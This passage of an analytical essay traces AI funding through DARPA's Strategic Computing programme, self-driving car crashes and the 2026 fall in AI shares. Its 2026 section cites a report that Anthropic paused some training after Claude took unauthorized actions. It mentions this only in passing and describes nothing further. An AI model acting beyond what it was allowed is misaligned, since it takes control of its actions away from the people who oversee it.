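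Accounts differ on why the work then stalled. Roland writes that DARPA changed the project's aims soon after the successful demonstration because of political pressure to deliver products. Carl Lizza, an Air Force officer on the project, complained that the team lost its freedom to "explore, create, postulate, and fail". The engineers chose safer, more conventional software. The Good Science Project instead says the Air Force chose to move towards a usable system, and it puts more weight on technical gaps. For example, the program could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres and predict where they would lead.

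Lizza and a colleague, Sheila Banks, supported the technical explanation in a 1991 paper. They wrote that the design often needed technology that did not exist, including better ways to reason with uncertain information and to check that an expert system was correct. The new deadline probably made these gaps harder to close. Officials called the final demonstration, in June 1992, an "unqualified success", but Lizza considered the project a failure. No such system was in regular use by the end of the decade.

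### Battle management

The Navy's programs worked much better. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, DARPA set up a test room that received the same information as the real command centre. The developers isolated it so that a mistake could not affect operations. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change.

The first expert system was installed in the room in June 1986. It tracked the readiness of ships and helped choose which to send on an assignment. By 1987 the Navy was using it routinely, and it took 90 minutes to do work that had taken staff about 15 hours.

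A second program ran aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, where it assessed threats and suggested responses. It was useful, though too slow to keep up with events. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they had to build it with invented data and wait for the Navy to tell them how it performed on real data.

The programs differed more in their tasks than in their customers' interest. An interested customer clearly helped the fleet program, but the Air Force was just as interested in the Pilot's Associate. The fleet program worked with orderly records about ships, and staff could wait an hour and a half for an answer. A pilot in combat needs one much sooner, and a vehicle has to interpret whatever appears in front of its camera.

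### Who cut the AI money

Strategic Computing never received the money in its original plan. The figures below, from Roland, are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |
| 1990 | 150 | under 100 |

The 1985 shortfall arose mostly because DARPA transferred some research to President Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1986 Congress cut military research, and a new law to reduce the federal deficit forced further cuts. Reagan exempted missile defence from those further cuts, so other programmes had to absorb more. James Tegnalia, who was acting director of DARPA after Cooper left, also held back computing money because he preferred weapons projects.

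AI came through these cuts fairly well. Strategic Computing's budget for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to under $25 million during 1986. Its AI budget fell only from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and then rose to $22.9 million in 1987.

The sharp cut to AI came after Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. The agency's spending on AI and robotics, inside and outside Strategic Computing, fell from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989. Spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. Strategic Computing's total budget recovered in 1988 but then fell again. Budget pressure alone can't explain the cut, though, because Schwartz moved some of the money from AI and the applications to other computing research.

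Schwartz thought that AI was possible in principle, but that its methods broke down on larger problems and nobody had the new ideas needed to fix them. He thought more money would not help, just as more oarsmen would not help anyone row to the moon. He believed that an agency with a small budget should behave like a surfer and wait for a promising wave, instead of swimming against the current towards a fixed goal.

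When he visited Carnegie Mellon, researchers showed him three years of measured progress in speech recognition, language and navigation. He told them he saw no new ideas, and one of them concluded that they "were going to get an 'F' regardless".

Schwartz did give more money to speech recognition and NavLab, and he began funding research on neural networks and machine learning. Feigenbaum, whose specialty suffered most, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly. Craig Fields, then DARPA's deputy director for research, backed the cuts and pressed for more, though he later restored much of the 1991 funding for basic AI research.

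Schwartz had good technical grounds for his view of expert systems. DARPA had wanted a general-purpose shell that could combine the best methods and work in any field, and its contractors had not managed to build one. Computer vision had also fallen far short of the plan. But the choice of director also mattered. His predecessor, the AI researcher Saul Amarel, had seen much of the same evidence, yet steadily raised spending on expert systems. By 1987 Kahn, Cooper and Conway had left, so nobody who had designed the programme was there to defend it.

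Schwartz chose to back parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. He had worked on a parallel machine himself, and had first dealt with DARPA when he applied for Strategic Computing money to develop it. Parallel computers had improved quickly, but they were better suited to scientific calculation than to AI. DARPA gradually shifted the programme to high-performance computing and dropped machine intelligence as the main goal. It published no annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988, and the programme ended without announcement on 30 June 1993.

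Funders cut AI spending out of prudence, mainly because of technical limits. Fading fear of Japan can't have caused the cuts, because they began while many Americans still saw Japan as a serious rival, before its economy collapsed in the early 1990s. The Japanese threat had brought money to computing in general, and DARPA could respond to it just as well with faster computers as with AI.

The hardware was also a risky choice. Thinking Machines, one of the parallel computer companies DARPA had supported most, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

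### Objections to military AI

The most organised opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The organisation grew out of an electronic discussion group about computers and nuclear war that formed at a Xerox research centre in 1981. Its members included Terry Winograd, who had written the blocks program that Lighthill praised.

They objected to Strategic Computing because they expected its applications to lead to machines that killed without a human decision. The unmanned scout could easily become a robot tank, and they asked how it would recognise friendly soldiers or children in its path. They also argued that computers were too unreliable for such decisions. Severo Ornstein, one of the group's leaders, said that AI had been "full of false promises and hype".

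Their greatest concern was nuclear war. Reagan had announced his missile defence plan in March 1983, weeks before DARPA first presented Strategic Computing to Congress, and many people thought the two were secretly connected. Critics argued that the software for missile defence would be too large for anyone to write without errors, and that an error might start a war. Cooper added to the concern at a Senate hearing by dismissing questions about whether a president would have time to approve an automatic response. Senator Joseph Biden replied that he did not want missile defence "in the hands of a man like you".

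There is no sign that these objections reduced funding for AI. Congress approved Strategic Computing in December 1983 despite them. Roland writes that the group's opposition improved the programme's standing in the Pentagon, where officers liked the idea of machines that could fight. None of the reasons he gives for the later cuts involves a fear of harm.

DARPA's later decisions support the same conclusion. In 1986 it added "smart weapons" to the programme, including an unmanned aircraft that would find and attack targets far behind enemy lines. This was close to what the critics had predicted. That year's deficit cuts also spared missile defence, the project the critics feared most.

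Cooper and his superior, Richard DeLauer, privately opposed missile defence and helped move it out of DARPA because they thought it would not work and would take money from better projects.

The critics were right that the technology was unreliable. A vision system that could confuse a tree with a road was not fit to choose targets. DARPA's managers treated this unreliability as poor performance, and it counted against AI only for that reason.

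### Did a logistics program repay the whole investment?

Defenders of DARPA's AI research often cite DART, a program that helped plan the movement of American forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland reports that DART "is said to have" contributed enough to the war to justify everything spent on AI during Strategic Computing. A better-known version of the claim, usually credited to DARPA itself, is that by 1995 DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI research.

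These are very different amounts. Strategic Computing's AI budget was about $20 million a year in 1986 and 1987, or roughly $200 million over ten years at that rate. If DARPA spent an average of $25 million a year on AI for thirty years, the second version would require $750 million in savings. The $25 million average is an assumption, but any reasonable figure would leave a large gap.

Roland gives no source or calculation for the claim. A proper estimate would compare the cost of moving the forces with DART to the cost without it, allowing for what planners could have done with ordinary scheduling software. Savings of hundreds of millions of dollars are believable for such a large operation, so the first version may well be true, but the second needs much better evidence. Either way, the benefit came more than three years after Schwartz began his cuts, and it would have gone to the military's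 transport budget, not DARPA's.

Other results are easier to confirm. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system recognised continuous speech from a vocabulary of 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy, though it took ten times as long to process the speech as the speaker took to say it. DARPA estimated in 1988 that the programme had helped train 100 PhD and 120 master's graduates in computer science.

### How people judged the two projects

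Garvey writes that American computer scientists called the Fifth Generation a failure after Japan's economy collapsed, and that many claimed never to have taken the threat seriously. They were judging the project partly by a goal that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had given it, taking over the world economy, which a basic research project with nothing to sell could hardly have achieved. Roland judges the project more favorably, crediting it with a significant contribution to Japan's computing infrastructure. He adds that the American lead in AI and software grew over the same decade.

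Both the Japanese project and Strategic Computing fell short of the intelligent machines their planners had hoped for, and Strategic Computing cost about twice as much. Garvey complains that nobody in the West held the American and European programmes to the same standard as the Japanese one. At a 1985 conference on Strategic Computing, one participant had already declared it a success because "we've got the money". Congress never asked for a full review of what its $1 billion had bought.

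## Self-driving cars: crashes, suspended permits and withdrawn money, 2018–2026

DARPA gave up on its driverless military vehicle in 1988. About thirty years later, carmakers, technology companies and venture investors were spending billions of dollars a year on self-driving cars, mostly hoping to run driverless taxi services. Much of that funding ended after 2021. The slump hit only one branch of AI, but investigators and regulators recorded the industry's accidents in detail, so it is possible to check whether funders left because of them.

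### Investment from 2021 to 2026

The most recent figures come from 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies that converts all amounts to 2025 dollars. CryptoRank reprints a separate count by the data company Crunchbase. Both sources report amounts in billions of dollars.

| Year | 虎嗅网 | Crunchbase, from CryptoRank |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11.1 | 12.7 |
| 2022 | no figure | 5.9 |
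| 2023 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 2024 | no figure | 3.5 by June |
| 2026 | 18.7 by the end of November | no figure |

The fall from 2021 to 2023 is 85 percent in one count and 55 percent in the other. The counts probably differ because the Chinese study covers only companies its compilers considered important. Either count may also miss money that a parent company spends on its own unit.

Both counts show far more funding in 2021 than in 2023, and in Crunchbase's figures nearly all of the fall came in 2022. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, which did not prevent the boom. A car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023, too late to have started the slump.

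Funding also fell in this period for AI companies that had no part in road crashes. 虎嗅网 finds that funding for business automation fell 86 percent from its 2021 peak to the average of the next two years. Medical AI fell 75 percent on the same measure, and computer vision, which peaked a year earlier, fell 67 percent. Interest rates had risen and technology shares had dropped. In November 2023 PitchBook reported that venture investment in all transport technology, including electric cars, was on course to end the year 70 percent below its 2021 total. Private investment in AI as a whole fell by only 28 percent, so investors were choosing which kinds of AI to abandon, but self-driving cars were not the only kind they chose.

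Investment has since recovered. S&P Global (2026) put private equity investment in American autonomous vehicles at $18.27 billion by May 2026, though this includes $1.75 billion for a maker of unmanned boats. Nearly as many companies raise money as before, but one now gets most of it. Cruise was the largest recipient from 2016 to 2021, with 23 percent of the total in 虎嗅网's figures. From 2024 to 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, received 68 percent.

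### Uber and the death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the federal government.

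The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour when its sensors detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian. It did not allow for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified an object, it did not use the object's earlier positions. By the time it calculated that a collision was coming, the car could no longer stop within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if that would only reduce the severity of a crash, and relied on the human operator to brake in that situation. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

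The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction, and that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" led to several contributing factors. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Its managers had already caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for overseeing the tests too loosely.

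Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its right to test there. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car. Almost a year later it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles an hour.

In August 2018 Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* suggested that the death and the industry's missed deadlines might help bring on a new AI winter. Even so, in 2019 Toyota, the parts maker DENSO and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $1 billion in Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. Debevoise & Plimpton, the law firm that represented Toyota, gives the resulting valuation as $7.25 billion in *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020).

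In December 2020, Uber handed its self-driving unit and $400 million in cash to a start-up called Aurora, and received about 26 percent of Aurora in return, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) puts the unit's value in the deal at about $4 billion, 45 percent less than in 2019. That figure looks too high because it includes Uber's cash. Uber, its employees and the outside investors together got 40 percent of a company worth $10 billion, and subtracting the $400 million leaves about $3.6 billion for the unit.

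The pandemic explains the timing of the sale better than the death does. The Associated Press story in Transport Topics (2020) describes Uber cutting back after the coronavirus badly hurt its revenue. Uber gave up its flying taxi division in the same week. The death had some indirect effect, since nine months without road tests and a year or more on a one-mile loop must have put the unit further behind its rivals. Nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that Uber hid what had happened.

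### Argo AI

Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their self-driving venture, in 2022, although it had never had an accident comparable to Uber's or lost a permit over one.

In 2016, Ford announced that it would launch a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021. It became more cautious about funding self-driving cars after missing that target. When it gave up on Argo, it told investors that large numbers of profitable self-driving cars were still a long way off, and it moved the spending to systems that assist a human driver.

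The date had looked doubtful for years. Popular Science quotes a 2018 estimate by Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. For companies to launch in the early 2020s, he said, the number of times a safety driver had to intervene would have to fall by more than 60 percent every year. It might instead fall by 20 percent in some years and by less than 10 percent in others. At 20 percent a year, a 60 percent drop takes about four years.

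虎嗅网 counted 95 promises about self-driving that came with a deadline, of which companies have kept six. Missed deadlines were so common that they can't explain why some companies closed and others survived, but they do help explain why investors turned away from the whole industry when financing became expensive. A company that needs another ten years costs far more to support than one that needs three.

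Argo's closure shows that a self-driving company could lose its funding without having hurt anyone. Other companies' crashes may still have contributed by making Ford and Volkswagen more pessimistic about rules, lawsuits or public trust. But if accidents had been the main cause of the slump, Argo should have been less likely to close than its rivals, yet it closed two years before GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

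### Cruise, the pedestrian and the missing footage

GM said in 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis in several cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging passengers in San Francisco in June 2022. By the autumn of 2023 Cruise's cars had been in a string of widely reported accidents there, some with fire trucks (Hull and Welch, Bloomberg, 2023), but the company still had its permit.

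The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes the accident that changed this. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met officials from the department and the highway patrol the next day. According to the order, the video Cruise played ended at the first stop, and nobody from the company mentioned that the car had moved again. The department found out from another government agency, asked for the full video, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise on 24 October.

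California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists the unsafe driving and the misrepresentation as separate grounds. It also says that testing posed an unreasonable risk to the public, though Cruise could continue to test with a safety driver. The suspension had no fixed end, and Cruise had to satisfy the department before getting its permits back. Cruise then stopped its robotaxis across the United States, according to *Cruise Control*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

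It is hard to say how much of this the omission caused. A car that drives off with someone trapped under it has a serious fault, and the department might have suspended Cruise's permit for that alone. But once a regulator catches a company withholding evidence, it also has to doubt everything else the company reports, including any claim to have fixed the fault. Full disclosure might not have prevented the October suspension, but it would probably have made the permit easier to recover.

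GM kept funding Cruise for almost 14 more months. In December 2024 it announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business. The announcement did not mention the accident. GM (2024) expected to save more than $1 billion a year, and moved Cruise's engineers to driver assistance and self-driving for private cars.

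Cruise's finances were reason enough for GM to stop funding its robotaxi business. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* reports that Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion since 2016, on revenue of less than $500 million.

GM's explanation is incomplete. The competition had grown partly because Cruise had taken its driverless cars off the road while Waymo was expanding, and a company has little reason to remind shareholders of an accident. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* calls the market both costly and "full of reputational pitfalls" for GM. Probably cost was the underlying cause, and the accident and the way it was handled brought the decision forward. GM could have waited for the permits if it had not been losing money, but it might also have tolerated the losses for longer with a working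 taxi service.

### Waymo's safety record

From 2021 to 2024, Waymo ran cars without a human at the wheel in four cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that the service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026. Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

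The best independent evidence on safety is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and years. Companies must report even trivial bumps involving automated cars to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report them. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash, judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and compared only the crashes that met this test with those that human drivers had reported.

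Waymo's cars crashed 68 percent less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, over about 50 million miles. That implies about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a gap much too large to be luck. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 percent less often.

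The method is probably a little unfair to Waymo, because people do not report every crash that a reasonable person would. Other weaknesses matter more. Waymo's advantage was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles but only 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) reports that Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars also stayed off freeways, which makes it hard to choose the right human mileage for comparison. Half of their crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, against 8 percent for human drivers, so Waymo's crashes would tend to be milder however well the cars drove.

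The cars in the study carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles. If Waymo drives one empty mile for each mile with a passenger, a journey involves twice the driving, and the rate becomes 2.56 crashes per million miles with a passenger. That is 37 percent lower than the rate for people driving their own cars. Human taxi drivers also drive around empty, so Waymo's advantage over them is closer to the original 68 percent.

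Waymo's own figures show larger reductions in crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the latest, which isn't comparable with the institute's because it counts only serious crashes. Insurers are not yet satisfied with either kind of evidence. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that one insurance trade association still wants claims data, including who caused each crash and what the repairs cost, before its members price automated miles differently.

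### Did caution keep Waymo funded?

Waymo now receives most of the industry's money. It expanded more slowly than its rivals had promised to, supplied the mileage figures that outside researchers needed, and avoided a suspension like Cruise's. This caution may explain its success, but there are at least three other explanations.

Waymo could move slowly because its owner, Alphabet, was both rich enough and willing to pay for years of testing with little income from passengers. Uber, by contrast, had to cut costs as soon as the pandemic hit its main business. GM, Ford and Volkswagen are large companies too, but they decided that they had better uses for the money.

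Survivorship bias is a more serious problem. 虎嗅网 counted 35 self-driving companies that raised money between 2016 and 2021, and studying only the winner makes its habits look like the reasons for its success. A fair test would include the careful companies that failed. Argo closed without a comparable accident, and Uber's unit was very careful after 2018 but still lost about half its value. Cruise received the largest share of the money during the boom, so investors were not favouring caution then.

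It is also unclear how much of Waymo's pace was its own choice. Driverless cars need permits, and San Francisco had asked the state's utilities regulator to let robotaxis expand only in steps, and only if they met safety requirements (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney applauds DMV decision and reiterates call on CPUC*, 2023). The regulator still approved unlimited expansion in the city for both Waymo and Cruise, so by late 2023 the rules were not the main thing holding Waymo back there. The technology may have been, since a company whose cars cannot yet handle a city will stay out of it whether or not its managers are cautious. Evidence that Waymo could have launched somewhere profitably and decided not to would settle the question, but none is public.

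An operator without a permit cannot carry passengers, and Cruise lost its permits because of one dangerous manoeuvre and one omission. Waymo avoided anything similar and kept its service running while investors were looking for a company whose service already worked. 虎嗅网 compares the first boom to an expensive audition, in which road tests and accident records eliminated most of the candidates before investment returned. On that view, safety affected which company got funded in the recovery much more than it affected total funding during the slump.

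### What delay costs

If driverless cars really are safer, holding them back leads to more deaths, though so far the number has been small. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers covering the 50 million miles in the institute's study would have caused less than one death on average. The study is far too small to measure the effect on deaths directly. Over the same miles, human drivers would have had about 139 more crashes than Waymo.

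Delay would lead to many more deaths if the fleet were large. Suppose that driverless cars could take over a tenth of American driving, that about 4,000 people a year now die in that tenth, and that deaths would fall in proportion to crashes. Each year of delay would then mean about 2,700 additional deaths if driverless cars crash 68 percent less often, or about 1,500 using the 37 percent figure that allows for empty miles. The assumption that deaths would fall in proportion to crashes is the weakest, since most of the evidence is from slow streets and fatal crashes usually happen at higher speeds.

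This argument applies only to a system that is already safer than the people it replaces. It does not support Uber's decision in 2017 to put one person in each car so that it could test more cars. Nobody had shown that those cars were safer than human drivers. In Uber's own later simulation, software from September 2018 braked in time to avoid the crash. The researchers needed tens of millions of miles of driving to establish Waymo's advantage, and they published the result about a year and a half after the last of those miles.

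## Delayed and restricted AI models during the 2026 fall in AI shares

In the autumn of 2026, shares in companies tied to AI fell sharply. That autumn Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training its next model and paused some releases for safety reasons. Nearly all of the fall came before Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November, so caution is unlikely to have caused it. By early December, the fall had not led to a slump in AI funding.

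### Why investors sold

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). On 30 October the index fell more than 3.5 percent and Intel's shares dropped as much as 30 percent (Slashdot, *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion*, 2026). On 5 November the index lost another 5.5 percent and closed at 24,315, about 12 percent below its record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). On 4 December it was at 24,187 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*, 2026), almost the same as a month earlier.

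Investors gave three main reasons, one of which was financing. US interest rates had risen late in the summer, which hurt the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out computing power for AI. By 5 November both had lost at least half their market value since the October record, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had never been higher.

Another reason for the fall was doubt about returns. Rapley (2026) wrote in *Tech stocks crash points to wider AI panic* that investors still had faith in the technology but wanted something concrete before they paid for more of it. Ted Parkhill, who runs an investment firm, told Reuters that the market was moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI".

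Investors also worried that companies would not be able to build enough data centres. The heavy selling on 5 November came two days after American voters overwhelmingly rejected data centres in local ballots (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). The Democrats won the midterm elections on the same day as those ballots, and investors thought the party might slow construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in building could put at risk about 30 percent of the American capacity expected in 2028.

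Bank of America's November survey of fund managers found the same worries. The "net overweight" in technology is the share of managers who hold more of it than their benchmark minus the share who hold less. It fell from 37 percent in October to 12 percent, the biggest cut since 2006, according to HedgeCo Insights' *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Only 16 percent of managers wanted companies to increase their capital spending, and 38 percent named the bonds of the giant cloud companies as the most likely source of a credit crisis. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that the share who considered an AI bubble the biggest risk to the world economy rose from 23 to 34 percent in a month.

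Only 3 percent of the managers predicted a recession, and managers held very little cash, so they were probably moving money from technology into other investments rather than panicking. None of these reasons involves danger from AI models.

### What happened to the money

A fall in share prices does not directly take money from AI research. When someone sells Nvidia shares, another investor pays the seller, and Nvidia's bank balance stays the same. The price matters to a company when it wants to issue new shares or borrow, or when shareholders press its managers to spend less.

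Spending was still rising when the fall began. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made more than $210 billion in capital expenditures from July to September, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies forecast $720 to $740 billion for all of 2026. They had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 to $225 billion for the last three months. They also gave early indications that they would spend more in 2027.

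Venture investors also put a record $698.3 billion into start-ups worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). AI companies took almost two thirds of the third-quarter total, according to Crunchbase figures in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

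These figures all end before the worst of the fall, and there is less evidence from afterwards. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record and began trading on 19 November. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) counted $9.5 billion in 30 notable American deals, not all of them in AI, in the week ending 5 December. For comparison, KPMG's worldwide total for the third quarter, reported in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), works out at about $13 billion a week. One good week proves little, but investors were clearly still putting in money.

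It is too early to rule out a slump. In the survey, 52 percent of managers expected at least one of the giant cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Cuts also take time to have an effect. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, so its spending could stay high for a while even after it decided to cut. These figures also exclude government research grants, which ARPA and Britain's Science Research Council cut in the 1970s.

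### The delays and restrictions of 2026

The earliest restriction came on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both events and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

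Anthropic's own decisions came later. At the start of September, Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported one pause. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced further steps on 30 November in an essay that also proposed new laws. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it. The steps held back different things:

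- **Training.** Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to protect the finished model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.
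- **Release.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Amodei wrote that these "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.
- **Use inside the company.** Anthropic limited its employees' use of one model during testing. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable ones, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains.

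Strictly, only the limits on release and use are deployment caution, since a training delay postpones a system that does not exist yet. Several news reports confused the two and described the training delay as a pause on releasing the next model. The difference matters for the cost, because the training delay lost Anthropic no current sales. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect the models the company already sold.

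### Which came first

| Date in 2026 | Restriction or call for caution | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | Government forces two Anthropic models off the market | |
| 1 September | News that Anthropic had paused some training | |
| 14 September | Investors react to AI executives' calls for a slowdown | Nasdaq falls 0.6 percent to 26,186 |
| 6 October | | Nasdaq reaches a record |
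| 30 October | | Nasdaq falls more than 3.5 percent |
| 5 November | | Nasdaq falls 5.5 percent to 24,315 |
| 19 November | | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its training delay and release pause | Anthropic's shares rise about 7 percent at the opening |
| 4 December | | Nasdaq at 24,187 |

The June withdrawal did not prevent a record in October. Anthropic's November announcement came more than three weeks after the worst day. The Nasdaq was only about half a percent lower on 4 December than on 5 November.

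Anthropic's delay is a poor explanation for the fall, because it involved only one company, few people knew about it, and investors readily explained the fall in other ways. Rumours might still have reached investors, since Anthropic had made its decisions some time before it announced them.

The market fall is also unlikely to have caused the delay by forcing Anthropic to save money, because the company had just raised $81 billion.

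### Does caution start slumps?

People who think caution starts slumps argue that investors fund AI because they expect it to grow quickly. Delays and restrictions slow that growth, they say, and so drive money away.

The best evidence from 2026 is the sell-off on 14 September. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* attributes it to calls for slower development that Amodei and other executives had just made. Nvidia fell 3.4 percent and the memory-chip maker Micron 5.3 percent. Companies that supply AI developers had the most to lose, since slower development would mean fewer orders for chips. Fitzgerald made the same connection when he predicted that the four big companies would make $1 trillion of capital investments in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market".

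The effect was small and did not last. If the Nasdaq's close on 5 November was 12 percent below its record, the record was about 27,600, so the index rose by roughly 5 percent in the three weeks after the September sell-off. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced an actual delay. This makes it hard to argue that the delay frightened investors, but it does not prove that they like caution, because newly listed shares move a lot and the essay contained other news.

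Earlier cases offer little support for the argument. The ALPAC report objected to the price of machine translation, and Lighthill objected to research without a clear use. MYCIN was not used in hospitals, mainly because it was slow and its makers ran out of money for the medical work. California did suspend Cruise's permits on safety grounds, but only after an accident, and GM kept funding the company for another 14 months.

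The opposition to data centres is a better example than any of these. Investors named it as a reason for selling, and many of the people opposing construction were worried about harm. Bruce Zaro, a fund manager quoted by Reuters, expected objections about strain on the power grid and water systems. People would have raised the same objections to a steelworks of the same size, so we can learn little from them about releasing AI models. But they show that public resistance can affect funding when it threatens to stop companies from building.

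A long industry-wide slowdown might also reduce investment considerably. Nothing in 2026 tested this, because the executives who called for a slowdown did not carry one out together.

### Does caution protect funding?

The opposite argument is that caution should protect funding. On this view, funders leave when results fall short of promises or when a system does serious harm, and developers can make both less likely by promising less and releasing systems carefully.

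Different people support different parts of this. Garvey blames broken promises for the American slumps. Drew McDermott gave a similar warning in 1984, when he asked researchers to discipline themselves. Senator fears a disaster followed by heavy regulation. Amodei adds a commercial reason. In the strategy he calls a "Race to the Top", good practices attract staff and sometimes customers, so other companies copy them.

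The claim that overpromising caused past slumps has good support, but there are exceptions. Makers of expert systems promised more than their customers could achieve, and sales fell far short of forecasts. But DARPA's speech researchers had modest targets and came close to meeting them, and they still lost funding for their second phase.

Self-driving companies kept only six of the 95 dated promises counted by Huxiu (虎嗅网). The count depends on which statements the compilers included, though the dates that Ford and GM missed are easy to confirm. Even so, by the same study's figures, investment in self-driving was higher in 2026 than at its 2021 peak. Investors apparently forgive broken promises once one company has a working service.

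The investors who sold in 2026 were mostly disappointed about profit. They complained about AI's cost, and few argued that it did not work. Holding back a model would not have addressed that complaint. More restrained claims about future revenue might have made the boom smaller and the fall milder.

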